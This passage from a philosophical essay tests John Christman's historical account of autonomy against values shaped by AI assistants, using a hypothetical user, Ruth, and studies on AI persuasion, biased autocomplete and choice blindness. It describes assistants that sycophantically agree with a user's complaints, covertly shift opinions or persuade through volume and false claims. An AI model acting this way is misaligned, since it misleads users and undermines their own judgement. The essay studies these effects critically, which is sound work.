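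On that reading the test raises a false alarm, because Jude would disown a love that is his own. Sometimes reflecting on a commitment weakens it. Christman imagines a woman who tells her partner of many years at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of their relationship. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may badly shake the relationship. Similarly, a commitment that was secure can begin to look doubtful to a person because she is examining it.

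Christman says his test doesn't require accurate self-knowledge. It works from the person's own point of view. He thinks her authority to speak for herself rests on moral and political grounds, not on special insight into her motives. In a democracy, people owe it to one another to let each person state her own values, even though she may often be wrong about what moves her. Stating a value in public also commits her to it, which helps make it hers.

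Christman's argument is a good reason not to overrule Jude. If he says that he is bound to Arabella, nobody else may decide for him that he belongs with Sue. But the argument doesn't show that his answer is correct. If non-alienation is necessary for authenticity, the test implies that his love for Sue is not his own, and the argument doesn't establish that.

The 2009 conditions offer two ways to avoid the false alarm. First, Jude would have to reflect under a variety of conditions, and he might not disown his love under all of them, since he eventually lets it move him. Second, one could argue that his upbringing distorted his reflection, if it severely limited his chances to question what it taught him. The second argument is risky because the only evidence of distortion may be that Jude disowns a love the reader is sure is his. The reader would then have decided the case before applying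 the test. Another reader might think Jude's sense of duty to Arabella is at least as much his own as his love for Sue. Christman has particular reason to be careful here, because in the same chapter he denies that people have a single true self.

A person who is content with an AI-shaped value could be in Jude's position. Suppose Ruth, in version A, is thriving on her own. Someone asks her to reflect on how the change came about, and she thinks of her mother eating alone on a Sunday, or of a principle she has held since childhood that a decent person doesn't take advice on her family from a machine. She feels ashamed and says the independence was never really her. Her alienation would be sincere, but her shame might have come from a rule that she never examined either. Before concluding that the value isn't hers, we would want to know whether she still disowns it once the shame has passed,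 and whether she goes on living by it in the meantime.

### A woman content to defer

The opposite mistake is harder to detect because nobody complains. Christman used the example of the subservient housewife against hierarchical accounts, and critics can use it against his own test. When she thinks about how she learned to defer to her husband, she may be grateful to her mother for teaching her and not want to repudiate anything.

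Natalie Stoljar makes this case against Christman in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preference Formation*, a chapter in Veltman and Piper's collection. She argues that people who have absorbed an oppressive norm deeply enough take it for a fact of nature, so they are unlikely to feel alienated from it or from the desires they build on it. Reflecting on how those desires developed wouldn't change their minds, because they see nothing wrong with that history. She credits the point to Paul Benson, who argued in 1991 that it is implausible to expect such people to repudiate the way their desires developed.

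Stoljar also argues that the test can favour the wrong desire. She uses Jon Elster's version of the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. The fox was frustrated and at odds with himself until he stopped wanting the grapes. On Christman's account, his desire for the grapes would alienate him, and he becomes more autonomous by losing it. Likewise, a girl whose family will never let her have a career may stop wanting one because the wish is painful. Her preference for housework then passes the test, although her earlier ambition would have failed it.

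Repeating the reflection in different circumstances may not help. Stoljar cites a *New York Times Magazine* report about an American town where a factory closed and many husbands lost their jobs. In several families the wife became the main earner, but the couple still regarded the husband as the head of the household. A preference that survives a change this large would probably survive any number of hypothetical reflections.

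Christman's remaining safeguard is that nothing may distort the reflection. He treats a lack of minimal education, or of exposure to alternatives, as a distorting factor, so he could say that the deferential woman's contentment doesn't count. Stoljar accepts that this might work, but says the theory would then no longer be neutral, because someone has to decide how much education is enough and which alternatives are adequate, and these are moral questions. She concludes that only a substantive account can explain what is wrong with such desires. Such an account might require that a person have morally adequate options to choose from, and wouldn't have to forbid deference itself.

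This drawback is real but smaller than Stoljar suggests. Christman can set the standard by what a person needs in order to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. He can judge what reflection requires without deciding whether deference is a bad way to live. He has reasons to keep value judgements to a minimum. Schnieder explains that Christman wants people with very different characters and convictions to be able to count as autonomous. A theory that denied this status to contented traditional wives would give people who already have little power less protection against interference.

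In *Coping or Oppression*, Christman considers a harder case than the deferential wife. Kaew, a young Thai woman, agrees to work in what she believes is a Japanese factory, but it turns out to be a brothel, where she has to work for four years to pay off a debt. She stays after the debt is paid and eventually becomes a manager who helps traffic other women. Irina, also forced into prostitution by traffickers, never stops hating it or planning her escape. Most people would say that Irina has kept more of her autonomy than Kaew, although they admire Abby for adapting to her accident.

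Christman thinks that whether Kaew is autonomous depends on how she understands herself, and that the injustice of her situation doesn't settle the question. He would call her autonomous if she sees herself as a resilient survivor who provides for her family and she meets the other conditions, but not if she could accept her life only because she had come to regard herself as worthless. He admits that it may be difficult or impossible to tell which is true, and he thinks Kaew should take part in deciding.

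The same distinction applies to deferential people. One woman defers because she thinks her own opinions aren't worth having. She lacks the self-worth that Christman now requires because he thinks competent, self-accepting choice is impossible without it. Another woman thinks well of herself and, having considered the matter, prefers that her husband decide. She passes the test, and Christman would say that she should. As Christman reports it, Benson later proposed that an autonomous person must be in a position to answer the challenges she thinks others might appropriately put to her. This might exclude more deferential people, such as a woman who refers every question about her life to her husband. Christman replies that much depends on which challenges are appropriate, and a deferential woman and her critics are likely to disagree about that.

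These cases mean that a person's contentment with an AI-shaped value is weaker evidence than it seems that the value is their own. In version B, Ruth may have found it painful to keep wanting closeness from a family she complained about every week. If she stopped wanting it partly to escape that pain, she would be at ease for the same reason as the fox, which wouldn't show that the new value is hers. An assistant that agreed with every complaint could have made it easier for her to give up the wish without noticing.

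But Ruth has an advantage over the deferential wife. She lived by other values for more than thirty years and can compare them with her present outlook, so if something is wrong with how she changed, she has a fair chance of feeling it. A child who had talked to the same assistant since she was six might have no earlier outlook for comparison.

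## Learning how an AI influenced a value

Ruth doesn't know everything that happened in the year that changed her. Christman's 2009 conditions have her reflect on her value in light of the processes that gave rise to it, "adequately described", but he doesn't say what an adequate description must contain. This rarely causes trouble for values formed by upbringing, because most people know roughly what parents want for their children and how they pursue it. But few users of an AI assistant know what its developer trained it to do, and they can't find out by rereading their conversations.

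A description of the AI's influence would still start with the conversations. It would cover what the assistant said and what it left out, but omissions are harder to establish because no line in the transcript records them. If the assistant in version B never asked how the Sundays looked to Ruth's mother, that counts as an omission only if a decent adviser would have asked.

Ruth would also need to know what the training had favoured. Developers commonly train a separate preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores as a reward when they train the assistant (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). Most preference data record what people like in the short term. If people tend to like answers that agree with them, the training will reward agreement even though nobody asked for it. But developers also train assistants on text they generate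 from written principles, so training on people's preferences may explain only some of what a given assistant does.

The assistant may have adapted to Ruth in particular. Perhaps it stored her old complaints and brought them up again, or matched her tone when she was angry. Someone could check this by putting the same questions to a copy of the assistant with no memory of her and comparing the answers.

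It also matters who chose what. In version B, the developer chose to train on users' approval, but nobody chose the effect on Ruth's family ties. In version C, the developer chose that effect. Ruth also chose to raise the subject of her family and to keep coming back to it, and a description that left this out would make her seem more passive than she was.

Ruth's history doesn't strictly include what she would probably value if she had never used the assistant, but Christman's own example depends on a fact of this kind. His revolutionary discovers that her torture is the *only* reason she is still devoted to the cause. If Ruth would have drifted away from her parents anyway, as many people in their thirties do, the flattery was a minor episode. Nobody can observe how her life would have gone without the assistant. The best evidence would be what happened to similar people who didn't use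 it, which could give a probability at most.

### Two true descriptions of the same year

Suppose someone asks Ruth, in version B, how she came to care so much about independence. She says, "It helped me see my situation." She can back this up, because before she started typing out her complaints, she had never admitted to herself that she turned down the job abroad mainly out of guilt. When she describes the influence this way, she is grateful for the year and doesn't want to give up the value.

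A friend who works in the industry gives a different description of the same year, which is also true: "Its training rewarded it for agreeing with you." Ruth now feels that she spent the year hearing her own views repeated back to her, and the value starts to seem like something that happened to her. She may well want to be rid of it.

Christman's 2005 wording supports the friend. He wrote that a person isn't autonomous if "some aspect" of how a trait developed would, if she knew of it, cause her to disavow the trait. Taken literally, this means that one alienating fact is enough, even if the rest of the story would reconcile her to the value. That makes the test too easy to fail, because almost any conviction has some unsettling fact in its past. G. A. Cohen gave an example from his own life in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He accepted a distinction in the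 philosophy of language largely because he had studied at Oxford, and thought he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. That fact bothered him, but it left out all the arguments he had read.

The 2009 wording seems to apply to the history as a whole, so Ruth should hear both descriptions together. But they won't help her much unless she knows how they are related, and for that she needs to know how the assistant would have responded to the opposite complaint. If it would have agreed just as readily that she lived too far from her parents, its agreement gave her almost no information about her situation.

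Suppose the assistant agrees with 95 of every 100 fair complaints and 90 of every 100 unfair ones. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that a complaint is fair by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If Ruth first thought a complaint about her mother was as likely to be fair as unfair, the assistant's agreement should raise her estimate that it is fair from 50% to about 51%. She thought she was getting a second opinion, so she may have raised it to 80%.

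Ruth's own description is still partly right. She could have learned something about her guilt by putting the complaints into words, whatever the assistant replied. It would be more accurate to say that talking helped her notice things about her life, but that she learned very little from the agreement she took as confirmation. After hearing that, Ruth might still keep the value or disown it, but she would at least know which of her reasons still held.

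### Which descriptions are adequate, and who decides

An adequate description can't be a complete one. A list of every numerical change to the assistant's parameters during training would be true, and useless to Ruth. One way to decide where to stop is to look at whether more facts would make a difference to her:

A true description of a value's history is adequate for a person if learning more facts about that history would not reverse her reaction to the value.

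By this standard, neither description of version B is adequate on its own if hearing the other would change Ruth's mind. The rule also avoids favouring the flattering story over the debunking one.

The test doesn't address how the history is worded. "Its training rewarded it for agreeing with you" and "it learned to be supportive" might report the same fact and get different reactions. Christman's phrase "over a variety of conditions" could help if we take it to include hearing the history in different words and in a different order. If Ruth's reaction depended on the phrasing, the test would have no clear result for her.

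Deciding which facts are relevant is a harder problem. Ruth might learn that the company's founder gives money to a political party she despises, and turn against everything the assistant helped her to think. The donations are loosely part of the history, but they have no bearing on how she came to value independence. Excluding them means that someone other than Ruth has judged what is relevant, but if they are included, a value could fail the test because of a mere association, which might persist even after she has rested.

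Everyone who could settle these matters has a limitation. The developer knows the most about the training but has a commercial interest in making it sound good. Independent researchers can measure how often the assistant agrees with unfair complaints, but they don't know what matters to Ruth. Ruth does, but she can only ask for facts she has reason to suspect exist. If she asks the assistant, sycophancy may affect its answer too.

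It seems best for evidence, rather than Ruth, to determine whether a description is true. An outsider may also object that the description omits something that would probably change her reaction, such as the reward for agreement. But Ruth should decide how much the omission matters, since otherwise the outsider would be deciding what she values. This fits Christman's view that people are entitled to speak for their own values, though whoever tells her the history still has a good deal of influence.

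### Whether people notice the influence

Recent experiments suggest that people often can't tell when an AI system is changing their minds, so they may be unable to supply most of the description of its influence themselves. These experiments mostly concern opinions about policy, though, not the organising values Christman has in mind.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, each participant rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human who tried to persuade her, and rated the proposal again. In the first experiment, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from randomly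 selected laypeople to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them.

In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved agreement by 13.9 points on average compared with the control group, while the elite debaters moved it by 8.3. None of the 275 human persuaders in those experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Forty-three debaters came back after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and they were still 4.1 points behind it. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

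The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

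Participants had great difficulty telling which claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the feeling that the other party had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. A person in Ruth's position may therefore sincerely say that an assistant helped her see her situation, but she can't judge whether it did by her sense of having learned something.

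These ratings measure whether people noticed bad information, not whether they noticed a change in their own attitudes. Experiments with biased writing assistants come closer to measuring that. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice the bias or realise that it had affected them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

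Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and their colleagues followed this up with two experiments on a total of 2,582 people. They reported the results first in the preprint *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* and then in *Science Advances* in March 2026. An AI assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side of an issue. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardised testing, the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote among the topics. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that people's views shifted by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. About three-quarters of participants called the biased suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, and even people who saw the suggestions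 but didn't use them moved towards the AI's position.

The researchers built the bias in on purpose, so their participants were closer to Ruth's position in version C than in version B. Naaman defended the choice to Scientific American, calling deliberate bias in AI tools a very plausible scenario. But influence through agreement may be even harder to notice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) had people judge whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then showed them a biased AI's answer and let them change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. Each disagreement gave them a chance to see the AI's influence on their answer. Ruth had no such chance in version B, since the assistant never contradicted her.

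Influence from a single conversation also wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the proposals again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Ruth talked to her assistant several times a week for a year, which might have kept renewing its influence. Her new value also had time to affect other things, such as where she applied for work. We can't infer from an experiment with one short conversation how much of that value would fade if she stopped talking to the assistant.

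### Telling people about the influence

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues also warned some participants about the AI's bias before the writing task and debriefed others about it afterward. The debriefing resembles Christman's test in one respect, since people learned something about how they might have formed their opinion and then reported what they thought. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the AI's influence.

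The participants learned of the influence and kept the opinion, like the man who thinks his upbringing was too strict but accepts how he turned out. But this doesn't show that they passed the test, because the messages gave them very little information. According to a passage quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, the researchers based the messages on those in real AI products. Such products usually warn only that an AI system may be biased or wrong. A user can't learn from such a message which of her sentences the assistant suggested, which side it favoured, or what people without the assistant thought. If she had already judged the suggestions balanced, she could reasonably suppose that the warning didn't apply to her.

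The survey also measured how much people agreed with a position, not whether they felt alienated from it. A participant could have kept her opinion on the death penalty while feeling uneasy about it, or changed her mind again without thinking the earlier opinion had been foreign to her.

People can also keep an opinion after the evidence for it is gone, without having reconsidered it. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones and told them at random that they had done well or badly. Even after learning that the scores were invented, people who had been told they did well rated their ability higher than people who had been told they did badly. The false impressions mostly disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions tend to persist after the evidence for them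 has gone.

This gives some reason to think that a fuller description would produce different results. But the study concerned people's beliefs about their own ability, and the debriefing removed all the evidence for those beliefs. Learning that an assistant was biased doesn't remove every reason for opposing the death penalty, and a participant may have had good reasons before she started writing. If she keeps her opinion after a debriefing, she may be stubborn or the opinion may be well founded, and her survey answers would look the same in both cases.

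To approximate the test better, researchers would show each participant her own draft with the assistant's suggestions marked, tell her how they had set up the assistant, and show her what similar people wrote without it. They would then ask whether she still held the opinion and whether she wanted to be rid of it, and ask again on other days. This would still cover only one opinion and one afternoon's influence.

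### People who disowned a value

Sharma and colleagues looked for cases in which people had actually turned against a value they got from an AI. They used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, without people reading them. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They distinguish potential distortion from actualised distortion, which has already taken place. A conversation has the potential to distort value judgements when the user hands moral judgements over to the AI, for example by repeatedly asking it whether she is a good person. The distortion is actualised only if the transcript contains concrete evidence that the user adopted a value or moral stance from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. The table gives the rates for this and the other two kinds of distortion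 they studied.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Actualised |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

With no cases in 1.5 million conversations, the usual statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate of detectable cases below about two in a million. This is reassuring only about cases that users mention to the AI. The classifier assessed one conversation at a time, so it would miss a user who came to regret a value months later, or who told her sister but not the assistant. Sharma and colleagues stress this limitation and compare it to the way people can lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

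The researchers must have found some actualised value distortion in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, because they report ratings for such conversations. These got fewer thumbs-ups than average, which is unsurprising because the definition requires regret. But conversations with moderate or severe *potential* for distorting values got more thumbs-ups than average. In the main sample, conversations about relationships and lifestyle, like Ruth's, had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, at about 8%.

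The definition of actualised value distortion looks a lot like alienation in Christman's sense. The classifier's instructions include looking for users who feel alienated from decisions they made under the AI's moral influence. They exclude genuine moral learning, where a user thinks about the AI's perspective and comes to feel that a new view represents her own values. On that basis, Ruth's change in version A wouldn't count as distortion, and it would very probably pass Christman's test.

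According to the instructions, signs of legitimate development include clarity or relief about the new view, and saying "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me". In Version B, Ruth would show both signs after a year of agreement. The assistant never had to argue her out of anything, so she had no reason to think it had convinced her. The classifier would have nothing to flag, although she might disown the value as soon as she learned how the assistant worked.

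Most users never receive anything close to an adequate description of how the AI influenced them, so the hypothetical condition in Christman's test rarely occurs in the data. Their lack of regret therefore can't show that they would pass. This is clearer in the findings about beliefs, where most users who had adopted false beliefs with the AI's encouragement kept them and expressed no regret.

Actual regret doesn't establish that a person would fail the test either. Suppose Ruth takes the job abroad and spends her first month there alone. One evening, she writes to the assistant that it talked her into not caring about her family and that this isn't who she is. The classifier should count this as actualised value distortion. But she might be homesick, and a few months later, with friends in the new city and full knowledge of how she came to hold the value, she might be glad of it again. Christman's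 test requires a reaction that holds up under a variety of conditions, and her message shows how she reacted under only one set of them. It is still better evidence than a guess about how she would react, because it records an actual reaction.

### Defending an opinion one didn't choose

Asking people to explain their values does not reliably uncover an influence they failed to notice. In choice blindness experiments, psychologists secretly replace a person's choice with a different one and ask her to explain it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches, and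 often explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) did the same with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They gave 160 people a paper survey of statements, including one that governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. A hidden patch on the clipboard then reversed two of the statements, so a person who had agreed with one now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

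Nothing suggests that these people were lying. They saw an answer in what they took to be their own handwriting and explained it as they would have explained any other, without realizing that it came from the experimenter's clipboard.

False answers can also have lasting effects. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered people's answers to political questions and measured their opinions again a week later. In both experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, opinions had moved towards the altered answers, and more so among people who had given arguments for those answers. Williams-Ceci suspects a related mechanism in her own results, and suggests in an interview for PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that changing what people write can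 change what they think.

People also misjudge how they would react. Johansson and colleagues described the photograph trick to participants who hadn't noticed it and asked whether they would notice such a thing, and 84% said they would. So Ruth's prediction that learning about the training "wouldn't change anything" isn't very good evidence of how she would feel if she learned about it.

In his 2005 chapter, Christman cites similar evidence from experiments in which people misidentify both an emotion and the artificial stimulus that caused it. He concludes that people routinely get their own motives wrong. He thinks his view survives this because the test doesn't require a person to correctly identify what moves her, as long as she takes responsibility for her decisions. He does require some consistency, so a person who keeps acting on conflicting desires that she won't admit to isn't competent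 in the relevant sense.

This works well for ordinary mistakes. A man who thinks he gives to charity out of kindness, when he mainly wants his neighbours' approval, can still be committed to giving. But Christman also applies his point about public commitment, that stating a value helps make it one's own, to people who are systematically mistaken about the value's source. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments defended the altered answers to a stranger, and some of them held those opinions a week later. It would be odd if the experimenter could give someone an authentic political opinion by changing her answer and asking her to explain it.

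Christman can avoid this result by distinguishing what a person is answerable for from what is authentically hers. By arguing for a position, she takes responsibility for it in the conversation and has to respond to objections. The position is authentic only if she would not be alienated from it after learning how she came to hold it. Someone who saw her original answer sheet next to the altered one would presumably often take the opinion back.

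The reply therefore handles mistakes about motives better than mistakes about history. Ruth doesn't have to know exactly why independence appeals to her, but she does have to reflect on a true account of the past year. The two kinds of mistake overlap when she rejects part of that account. She might hear that the assistant's agreement moved her and answer, "No, I'd been thinking about it for years." If the test allows her to ignore the evidence, she can invent an explanation that lets any value pass, whatever its history. But if she has to accept the experts' account of her motives, she no longer speaks for herself.

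A reasonable compromise is to require Ruth to consider the evidence that the assistant influenced her, but not to agree that it did. The researchers in the choice-blindness experiments could produce the original answer sheet. Ruth may have similar evidence on her phone, such as a message to a friend from the month before she started using the assistant, calling Sunday at her parents' house the best part of her week.

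## Reflecting with an AI's help

Ruth could get help going through the evidence. Suppose that in version B she gives the year's conversations, about 150 at three a week, to a second AI system from a different company and asks it to help her think about how she changed. The second system had no part in forming her value, but it could easily affect what she thinks of that value.

Christman accepted a human version of this in 1991. He granted in a footnote to *Autonomy and Personal History* that some people need therapy before they can reflect on their motives, and so need it to be autonomous. On this view, accepting help doesn't stop the reflection from being one's own.

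His reasoning doesn't depend on the helper being human. If Ruth can't remember 150 conversations well enough to see a pattern in them, but software can find it, she may need the software for the same reason another person needs a therapist. But Christman's remark is only about access to one's motives. It doesn't imply that everything a patient comes to believe in therapy is true, or that it is her own view rather than the therapist's.

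One way to tell is to see what happens once the help stops. A patient may need a therapist's help to discover that she resents her brother, and afterwards notice the resentment herself at family dinners. If she believes she resents him only for a few hours after each session, the belief probably still depends on the therapist. Similarly, Ruth could need help to discover something about the past year but not to go on accepting it.

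### Why reflecting alone may not be enough

Christman's test relies on hypothetical reflection, sustained under a variety of conditions, that hardly anyone carries out. Many people think hard about their values only after something like a divorce, and then mostly in one mood. An AI system could bring actual reflection closer to this standard. It could ask Ruth the same question on her mother's birthday and again after a family argument, and save her answers for her to compare.

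Memory is another weakness. The psychological research that Christman reviews in his 2005 chapter suggests that people credit themselves with their successes, blame circumstances for their failures, and find flaws in unflattering evidence. They also remember selectively when they want to believe they have some desirable trait. Ruth would like to think of herself as independent-minded, so she might remember the two occasions when she argued with the assistant and forget the rest. A system with the transcripts wouldn't have to rely on her memory.

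People are especially likely to miss a bias that agrees with them. Buijsman and colleagues report that in the 2023 experiment with the opinionated writing assistant, 30% of participants detected the assistant's bias when it contradicted their existing opinion, but only 10% did when it matched. Ruth's assistant agreed with her for a year, which made her less likely to notice any bias it had.

Some people already reflect with an AI's help. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions about talking to chatbots. Users turned to chatbots to process emotions, rehearse difficult conversations and think about their own beliefs, partly because a chatbot is always available, doesn't judge and lets them confide without burdening a friend. The researchers warn that people who post on Reddit may not be typical users, but the same reasons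 could apply to Ruth. She might find it hard to tell anyone she knows that she suspects a chatbot of changing how she feels about her family.

### Facts and questions

The second system could help Ruth by giving her facts, asking questions, proposing an interpretation, or telling her what to conclude. These kinds of help leave her with different amounts of the reflection to do herself.

The system interferes least with Ruth's reflection when it reports facts. Suppose it reports that the first assistant agreed with 212 of her 220 complaints, and quotes the eight exceptions. Ruth can check the quotations, and what she then feels about her independence is as much her own reaction as if she had reread the conversations herself. The choice of quotations could still mislead her. If the system quoted only the cruellest things she wrote about her mother, the quotations would be accurate but would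 push her towards shame, so she should ask to see the whole list of her complaints.

Questions can also help without supplying an answer. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) wants designers to build AI systems around Socratic questioning. He worries that AI systems will otherwise steer people by the way they present choices, much as an employer steers staff into a pension plan by enrolling everyone who doesn't opt out. He argues that a change of view can be a person's own even if somebody else's question prompted it, because she reaches the new answer using her own judgment.

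Koralus takes his example from introductory philosophy courses. A student believes that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks whether a person knows it is noon if he reads the time from a broken watch that happens to show the right time. Most people say he doesn't, and so they begin to doubt the definition. For Koralus, it makes no difference whether the student thought of the question herself or heard it from Socrates.

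Questions can also manipulate people. Koralus imagines opening a food delivery app in a hurry. He would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, but the app asks if he has seen what is most popular in his area, and he orders that instead for fear of missing out. He would not have made this choice if he had stopped to think.

He separates the two cases using the idea of erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means having to do with questions). A person's judgement is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever question she took on from an appropriate range. A question from outside preserves her autonomy if it helps her towards that state. She doesn't need to have considered any of the questions already, but she has to respond to them when they come up.

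This resembles Christman's test, since both philosophers look for a judgement that would remain stable under reflection that may never take place. But Koralus doesn't include a separate condition about the person's history, so a hypnotist's victim who calmly answered every question about an implanted value could count as in equilibrium. Koralus could reply that "How did you come to think this?" is one of the appropriate questions. That would bring his view close to Christman's, but he would need a way to handle a hypnotist who had implanted the answer to that question too.

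It is also unclear who decides which questions are appropriate. Koralus thinks that communities that investigate a subject gradually develop a shared sense of what a good answer has to withstand. He wants an AI system to draw on the communities its user belongs to or would like to join. Two years ago Ruth might have chosen people who live near their parents, and now she might choose people who have moved abroad. Her new value would then help select the questions she used to examine it, unless the system also drew on the community she would have chosen before.

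Koralus doesn't think people must answer every question. Someone having a lovely dinner with friends doesn't have to ask whether she could be having dinner with even lovelier friends. In version B, the first assistant may have kept asking Ruth something similar about her Sundays. A question such as "When did you first feel trapped by your family?" would be worse, because it presupposes that she felt trapped. The second system could ask which of her complaints she would still make today, or what she used to like about Sunday at her parents' house, since she once called it the best part of her week. Whatever she then concluded would be her own in much the same way as the philosophy student's answer.

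Koralus models an AI's help on that of a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the central questions but doesn't try to win her over. The student may not even find out what the tutor thinks. Koralus acknowledges that the tutor's own view still guides which questions come up, so this kind of help isn't neutral, but it leaves the student free to answer differently. He adds that the AI system must aim at the truth, protect the user's privacy and remain under her control, so that a company or government can't quietly change how it works.

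Koralus cites a 2024 study as an early sign that this is feasible. In it, conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The study is limited support for using such systems on values, because evidence can show that a conspiracy theory is false, but it can't show in the same way that Ruth should care more about her independence than about Sunday lunch.

### Making people stop and think

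Buijsman and colleagues make a more modest proposal, which designers could build into ordinary assistants. They suggest that a shift in a person's values can be authentic only if she can become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her practical identity. They therefore recommend "positive friction", meaning design choices that interrupt the user so that she thinks about what she is doing. Other researchers have proposed such interruptions for decisions about data privacy. Ruth's assistant might pause after her tenth complaint about her mother and show her what she wrote about her mother in the first month.

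They acknowledge that more research is needed on how well friction supports reflection. The warnings in the autocomplete experiments didn't work, but they were general, and Ruth would find it harder to dismiss her own earlier words as irrelevant.

Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to adapt to the user's values, rather than the user adapting to the system's. They intend this to protect people whose cultures the leading models represent poorly. Such adaptation could have prevented a change like Ruth's if the assistant had kept to the values she started with. But a system that adapts to whatever she currently says she values might be hard to distinguish from a sycophantic one.

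### Interpretations and verdicts

An interpretation uses the facts to give an account of who someone is. The second system might tell Ruth that she spent thirty years looking after other people's feelings and has at last begun to look after her own. Or it might tell her that she is a devoted daughter who went through a difficult period and let a machine talk her out of something she loved. Both accounts could fit the transcripts. Ruth would probably keep her new value if she accepted the first, but might well feel alienated from it if she accepted the second.

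This is particularly difficult for Christman because he judges a value by its place in the person's autobiography, so an AI that supplies the autobiography also supplies much of the standard for judging the value. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, describes how personalised systems can generate material that people work into the stories they tell about themselves, which blurs the boundary between their own expression and the system's.

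It is unclear whether a borrowed story distorts reflection in Christman's sense. In 2005 he described distorting factors, such as drugs and intimidation, as ones that "guarantee" a particular result. A suggested interpretation rarely guarantees a result, because Ruth can reject it. But it could make one result far more likely, and Christman's wording doesn't settle whether that counts as distortion.

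A reasonable standard would require Ruth to have heard at least one serious alternative to the story she accepts. Explaining why the story suits her wouldn't be enough, since people in the choice-blindness experiments fluently explained answers they had never given. The variety of conditions in Christman's test could also include different helpers and some time without any. If Ruth still saw the year the same way a month after she last spoke to the second system, there would be more reason to treat the reaction as hers.

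Examining a commitment can weaken it, as with the woman who reconsidered her relationship, so an AI's help can also create alienation. If a system asked Ruth every week whether her independence was really hers, the repeated questions alone might make it seem foreign to her. She could then disown a value that would have been secure if she had thought about it carefully a few times and left it alone.

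The system leaves Ruth the least to do when it gives her a verdict, such as "This value isn't yours." For Christman, the right to speak for one's values doesn't depend on knowing them best, so even a system that knew more than Ruth about what moves her wouldn't be entitled to answer for her. Quante notes that Christman allows an onlooker to carry out the hypothetical reflection on someone's behalf, so the system could present its verdict as a prediction of how she would react. But even an accurate prediction wouldn't be her own reaction, and hearing it might change how she reacts.

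Ruth could also accept the system's verdict without becoming alienated, because alienation is partly a feeling, and she can't take a feeling on trust the way she can a judgement. If she agrees that her independence isn't hers but goes on enjoying it, she has adopted the system's opinion about her value without changing her own reaction to it.

An AI's regular verdicts on someone's values might do harm even if they were usually right. In an article on paternalism, Christman argues that whether a person is autonomous can depend on what someone trying to help her does. Someone who gets used to being told which of her values are real may stop trusting her own judgment about them, and Christman thinks that an autonomous person needs some sense of her own worth. A verdict is more useful if Ruth treats it as an opinion to argue with and asks what it is based on.

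### A helper that takes one's side

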